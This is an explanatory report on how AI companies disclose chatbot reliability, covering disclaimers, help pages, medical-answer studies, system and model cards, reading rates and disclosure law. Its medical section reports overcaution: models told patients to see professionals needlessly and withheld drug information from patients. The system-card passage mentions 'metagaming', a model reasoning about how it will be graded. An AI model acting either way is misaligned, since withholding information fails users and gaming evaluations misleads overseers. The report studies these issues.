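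Explaining that the list is incomplete may not be enough, since Mitrevska and colleagues report that the implied truth effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy. Pennycook and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they also marked some true headlines as verified, because people could then see that an unmarked headline might not have been checked.

An AI company could do the same by publishing its good results along with the bad ones. In the example, it would list 12 subjects as weak and 48 as reliable, leaving 40 it had not tested. Each of those 40 would still have a 20% chance of being weak, and users could see that they were on neither list. A general caution is most useful for subjects like these.

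## What AI companies show users and what users read

Shoppers see a Nutri-Score grade while choosing the product it describes. AI users, by contrast, see a company's vaguest message under every conversation and have to look for the documents that contain its most specific information.

### On screen and on the help pages

Google's Gemini and ChatGPT both show users a blanket warning. Gemini's permanent footnote reads "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", according to BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*. Kıyak and colleagues tested ChatGPT's version on medical students. Such wording has hardly changed since February 2024, when Hugging Chat, a chatbot from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, warned that "Generated content may be inaccurate or false".

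In its design examples *Hugging Chat* and *Google Gemini*, Microsoft says these lines make clear how well each system can do what it does. That seems generous, because a user who reads "may be inaccurate" learns only that the error rate is above zero. Microsoft also advises designers to test measures against over-reliance with real users and warns that such measures can backfire. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), for example, some participants took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty.

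The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying in 2025 that OpenAI will advise users to double-check answers until ChatGPT is "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains". GPT-5, OpenAI's model then, was wrong about 10% of the time. By Turley's standard, a chatbot that beat experts in 99 subjects out of 100 would carry the same warning as one that beat them in none. That is a reasonable test for when to drop the warning altogether, but it doesn't explain why the warning has to be the same for every subject.

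The companies' help pages provide more information. The table draws on OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* and Mistral AI's *Can I trust the models' output?*, which covers Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat.

| Chatbot | General advice | Particular weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
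| ChatGPT | Treat it as a first draft and check important information | Dates, invented quotations and references, recent events, whether it wrote a given text |
| Claude | Don't use it as the only source, and scrutinise high-stakes advice | Current events, convincing quotations with no basis, context missing from summaries of web pages |
| Gemini | Double-check, and don't rely on it for medical, legal or financial advice | Facts about people, how Gemini itself works |
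| Le Chat | Check whether responses are accurate | Limited understanding of the world and events |

Some of these are useful targeted warnings. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may give a confident, invented answer when a teacher asks whether it wrote a pupil's essay. Google says Gemini can misrepresent how it works, which matters to anyone who asks Gemini about its limits. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* explains that errors are more likely when a question is ambiguous, involves very complex or specific details, or depends on recent information. A voter could apply that to a question about a registration deadline, which is both specific and recent.

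None of the help pages gives an error rate for any subject, so readers can't tell whether invented references are rare or so common that they should avoid using the chatbot to find sources. Users also have to leave the conversation to find the advice, and most will probably do so only after something has gone wrong. Anthropic seems to have written its page's title, a complaint about misleading responses, for these users.

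### Disclaimers inside medical answers

A chatbot can also put a caution in the answer itself. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that this had become rare. They asked 17 language models 500 medical questions from common internet searches, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The average disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

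The yearly averages cover different sets of models. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, accounts for most of the 2024 figure. But the rate also fell within companies, from 26.3% to zero at OpenAI, from 7.3% to 1.8% at Anthropic, and from 6% to zero at xAI. The decline therefore looks real for the models and questions in the study.

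The old disclaimers were also poorly targeted. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can do immediate harm. The models that interpreted medical images targeted them better, adding disclaimers more often to images with worrying findings, such as probable cancers, than to healthy ones. More accurate image models gave fewer disclaimers. Sharma and colleagues consider this a safety concern because even an accurate model is no substitute for a doctor, but it also means that disclaimers were more common in the models that made more errors.

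Whether disclaimers have disappeared depends heavily on what counts as one. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, and found that 97% of 908 answers from four models pointed the patient to a medical professional. The questions came from real patients on online consultation sites. The models gave more urgent advice in more urgent cases, so their caution was somewhat informative. But a doctor and a psychologist had judged that online advice was enough, at least at first, for 34% of the questions, and three of the four models usually told even these patients to see a professional.

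A larger audit, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026), collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about 19 invented cases, most of them involving mental illness. About 85% of the answers recommended consulting a professional, and 11% stated that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The first figure may be a little high, because an AI did the counting. In a sample that people also checked, the AI found such recommendations in 85% of answers and the people found them in 74%. Twenty-one models gave the "not qualified" disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave it in 91%. The rates showed no clear pattern across companies or model generations, so the near-zero average for 2025 does not describe every model now in use.

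Disclaimer rates also depend on the exact questions asked. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave disclaimers in four fifths of its mental health answers in Sharma and colleagues' study. In Flathers and colleagues' study, it gave them in only 12% of answers when the question came from a patient and 24% when it came from a relative. There is a similar gap between X-ray studies. Sharma and colleagues found that OpenAI's models gave disclaimers on 1% to 2% of chest X-rays by late 2024, whereas *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. That study seems to have used a broader definition, which included statements that a medical team must review the image.

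Models that rarely give blanket disclaimers can still give specific warnings. Flathers and colleagues found 541 answers that mentioned benzodiazepines, a group of potentially addictive sedatives, as a treatment for anxiety. All but two included a time limit, a warning about dependence or a statement that the drugs are not a first choice. These warnings probably help a patient more than a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor, but they concern the drugs' risks, not the chance that the AI is wrong about the drugs.

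When models were cautious with patients, they sometimes also gave them less information. When Flathers and colleagues asked an open question about binge-eating disorder, the models suggested lisdexamfetamine, the only drug American regulators have approved for it, in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to relatives and 18% to patients. Patients may be better off discussing such a drug with a doctor, but they can't bring it up if they have never heard of it.

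These researchers all sent prepared questions straight to the models, and referrals were nearly universal in the answers. Real conversations look less reassuring. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined 100 health conversations from each of four countries in the global South and rated 128 of the 400 as high-risk. In 56 of those, or 14% of the whole sample, ChatGPT went beyond what it could safely answer without referring the user to a professional, or failed to point to urgent care in a probable emergency.

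### System cards and usage policies

The detailed information is in system cards, which have become very long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published on 9 June 2026, runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary posted on the website LessWrong. At two minutes a page, it would take more than ten hours to read. The commentator, whose audience mostly doesn't read system cards, admits to skipping parts of it. Anthropic published another system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, less than three months after this one.

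The contents suggest that the companies write mainly for safety researchers, officials and developers. The September card opens with the model's progress in coding, knowledge work and science, then explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming" (where a model reasons about how someone will grade it). This information matters for deciding whether a model is safe to release, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to trust an answer about a tax form.

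Companies can correct a system card after publication, which they can't do with a printed label. Two days after the June card appeared, Anthropic corrected several figures that were labeled Mythos instead of Fable. OpenAI revised its card after six days to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Anyone who read either card on the first day would have had to return to it to see the changes.

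Comparing companies is even harder. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) found that system cards differ in their sections, measurements and risk categories, and that most focus on the model and leave out the rest of the product. The rest of the product matters in the voting test, for example, because Claude's answers about deadlines depend on whether Anthropic has connected it to official data.

Some developers have tried to add a shorter summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* gives the main safety findings in a numbered list and directs readers to the full card. One item reports that the model handles high-risk requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is informative for readers who know how safe Sol was. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes presenting the same test records in two views, a plain-language summary that everyone sees first and a research view for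 specialists. Where the research view lists missing technical settings, the summary explains that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

People seem to prefer a shorter document. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a card on an AI system's risks and benefits with a full report, in a study of 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 ordinary people. The ordinary people rated the card's usability 63 out of 100 and the report's 49. These ratings don't show whether the card helped people rely on AI more wisely.

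Usage policies are shorter than system cards and name specific subjects. OpenAI's policies, revised in October 2025, forbid people to use its services for tailored legal or medical advice without involving a licensed professional. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires businesses that offer consumers advice in fields such as law and health care to have a qualified person review it. The companies choose these subjects for their legal and practical stakes, not for the AI's error rate, so the rules don't show users where the AI is most likely to be wrong. For example, Claude may be better at explaining a blood test than at giving a voting deadline, but only the blood test falls into a restricted field.

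### What model cards contain and what readers understand

Researchers know much more about model cards on Hugging Face, a site where thousands of developers share AI models. Mitchell and others proposed model cards in 2019 so that developers would report intended uses, unsuitable uses and performance for different groups of people. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 models that were on the site in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

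About 74% of the cards had a section on how the developers trained the model, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Only about 7% of all the models on the site had a card with a limitations section. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of cards had one. But 89% of those sections contained a disclaimer, such as that the model was not for use in real products, so detailed documents can contain blanket warnings too. Evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test, which can hide serious weaknesses with particular groups or tasks.

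Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) checked cards by hand for *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* and similarly found that many developers used the name "model card" without supplying the information that the 2019 proposal called for. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) found that developers stress their models' capabilities and reliability and neglect matters such as fairness and users' autonomy.

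Newer samples look better. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found descriptions of unsuitable uses in roughly 60 of 100 cards, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) found information on intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 cards for popular models. Because the samples are small and the two papers looked for different things, they can't establish how much disclosure has improved since 2022.

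Liang and colleagues also tested whether adding a detailed model card increases downloads. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote cards averaging almost 600 words for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers then compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. In the first batch, of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29% (95% interval 11% to 48%), with no significant change in the comparison group. In the second, of 26 models, they rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group. The American Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the second batch, but the two batches together are weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

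Better model cards wouldn't necessarily increase downloads, because some people would read a good limitations section and decide that the model is wrong for their purpose. A rise in downloads might mean that the cards helped people find suitable models, or only that a well-presented model looks more trustworthy.

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) first interviewed ten experts, who all doubted that a non-expert would understand a standard model card or know what to do with it. They then gave a standard card to 20 business and data analysts who used such models at work but had no formal training in the field, and watched them use it. The model simply classified a sentence as positive or negative in tone, but almost half of the analysts could not correctly explain this from the card. Three of those who could were unsure that they had understood it.

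The analysts then tried an interactive card. It stated the model's purpose in plain language at the top and let them enter their own sentences and see how the model performed for different groups of people. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. The order partly explains these results, because everyone saw the standard card first and then watched a demonstration of the new one. Crisan and colleagues also changed the layout, wording and interactive features at the same time. They think many of the improvements, such as highlighted warnings and explanations of the charts, would work just as well in an ordinary document.

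Even the better card did not help much with unsuitable uses. One analyst asked how anyone was supposed to know what an unintended use was. Another, in a paid, hour-long session with a researcher watching, said they lost patience after 30 or 40 seconds if the information took too much effort to find.

### How many users read the documents

Download counts and interviews with analysts are weak evidence about ordinary chatbot users. People who download models from Hugging Face are usually programmers choosing a component, and the model card is on the page where they choose it. Their software may also download the same model repeatedly without anyone looking at the page. ChatGPT users don't download a model or come across its system card when they go to ask a question.

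Searches found no figures on how many chatbot users open a system card or a usage policy. AI companies could work this out from their web traffic. Until they publish those figures, the best guide is research on other long documents that people could read before using a product.

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen studied how 48,154 monthly visitors browsed the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found a less extreme result in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, an experiment in which 543 students signed up for an invented social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and the others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour. The terms of service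 required users to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this and another alarming clause.

If system cards are like software licences, one or two users in a thousand open them. By the earlier calculation, a one-line warning that covers half of an AI's weak cases then needs to influence at most four users in a thousand to do as much good as the system card. Even this overestimates the card's benefit, because not everyone who opens it learns from it.

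People might read system cards more or less often than licences and privacy policies. Curious users have more reason to open a system card, because it could help them use the product, while a licence contains legal terms that most people assume they can't change. But the software shoppers had a link to the licence on the site where they were buying, and the students came across the privacy policy during sign-up, whereas chatbot users have to know that a system card exists. Even if the true figure is several times higher or lower than one in a thousand, very few users learn an AI's limits directly from its system card.

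A document can be useful even if few people read it. Economists use the term "informed minority" for the idea that if enough careful customers read the terms, companies will improve them for everybody. Bakos and colleagues doubted that this worked for software licences because so few customers read them. It may work better for AI, because a hospital or bank that is about to buy thousands of accounts can pay someone to study a system card, and an AI company that loses such a customer over a weakness has good reason to fix it. One person can also read hundreds of pages and pass on the main points to others, as in the LessWrong commentary.

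Both routes have limits. A bank will press for improvements that matter to banks, which may not include more accurate answers about voting deadlines. Specialists who summarise a system card choose what interests their audience, and they can easily leave out a condition, as two accounts of the experiment on AI employees did. Outside tests such as Gardner's may serve the public better than the companies' documents, because the testers start from a question that ordinary people ask.

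### How users question answers in real conversations

Users who have read nothing can still question what a chatbot tells them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how often users do this in two collections of real conversations, one that people had shared publicly and one from people who had agreed to let researchers record their chats. An AI classified 368,644 user replies to chatbot answers that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of these replies, users either checked the answer (asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?") or challenged it (disputed or corrected it).

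Users questioned the AI more than the reading rates for documents might suggest, but the questioning was unevenly spread across conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, over 70% of those replies contained checks or challenges. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) than help with writing (5%). One likely reason is that programmers soon find out when a suggested fix doesn't work.

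Users questioned answers slightly more when the AI used cautious language. When the AI expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. When it suggested that the user verify something, both ratios were more than 20% higher. Users also checked and challenged more when the answer included a disclaimer. These correlations don't show that the wording caused the questioning, because an AI may hedge most on difficult topics, where users would have had doubts anyway.

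The answers were often hard to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a written web address. Biswas and Lin warn that their method wrongly counts some answers as appealing to authority, and that the records may have lost some links. Users who asked "Are you sure?" were also relying on the system that had made the claim to check it.

Biswas and Lin did not establish which answers were correct, so their study can't show whether users questioned the right ones. A rate of 28.7% could reflect good judgement or random suspicion. The researchers also saw only what people typed next. Someone who looked up a deadline on an official website and then continued the conversation would count as accepting the answer, and someone who left without replying would not count at all. The conversations end in 2025, and people who share their chats may not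 be typical users.

### What the law requires

European law has separate duties for the simple notice and the detailed document. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, which may exempt a product as well known as ChatGPT. The notice is even less specific than "AI can make mistakes", because it contains nothing about errors. Its purpose is to prevent deception, so it would be unfair to judge it as a guide to reliance. In the sycophancy experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a similar notice had no detectable effect.

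Article 13 is much closer to capability disclosure. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to provide instructions that state the accuracy found in testing and the known circumstances that could reduce it. Where appropriate, they must also report how the system performs for particular groups of people. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses such as recruitment. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

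Those instructions will go to "deployers", the organisations that use the system in their work. An employer, for example, will learn how accurate its screening software is, but the applicant may not. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk category. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to describe the models' capabilities and limitations to companies that build products on them, but not to the people who use those products. European law therefore gives the most specific information to the organisations most likely to study it, and relies on them to protect everyone else.

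American rules vary by state and mostly concern the simple notice. Utah requires businesses to disclose that a customer is talking to an AI if the customer clearly asks, and requires people in licensed professions to disclose this without being asked in some high-risk conversations. Since November 2025, New York has required makers of AI companions to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to remind them at least every three hours in a long conversation. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a notice where a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human. The law also requires that users known to be minors be reminded every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Repeating the notice addresses forgetting, but people also learn to ignore a message that never changes.

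Another California law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new model. The report must describe the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and the largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A company can comply without stating how often the model gets ordinary questions wrong.

California's rules on messages from clinics are more practical. Since January 2025, a health provider that uses generative AI to write to patients about their medical condition has had to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The provider can leave out the disclaimer if a licensed professional has reviewed the message. The disclaimer therefore helps patients distinguish unreviewed messages from those a professional has checked.
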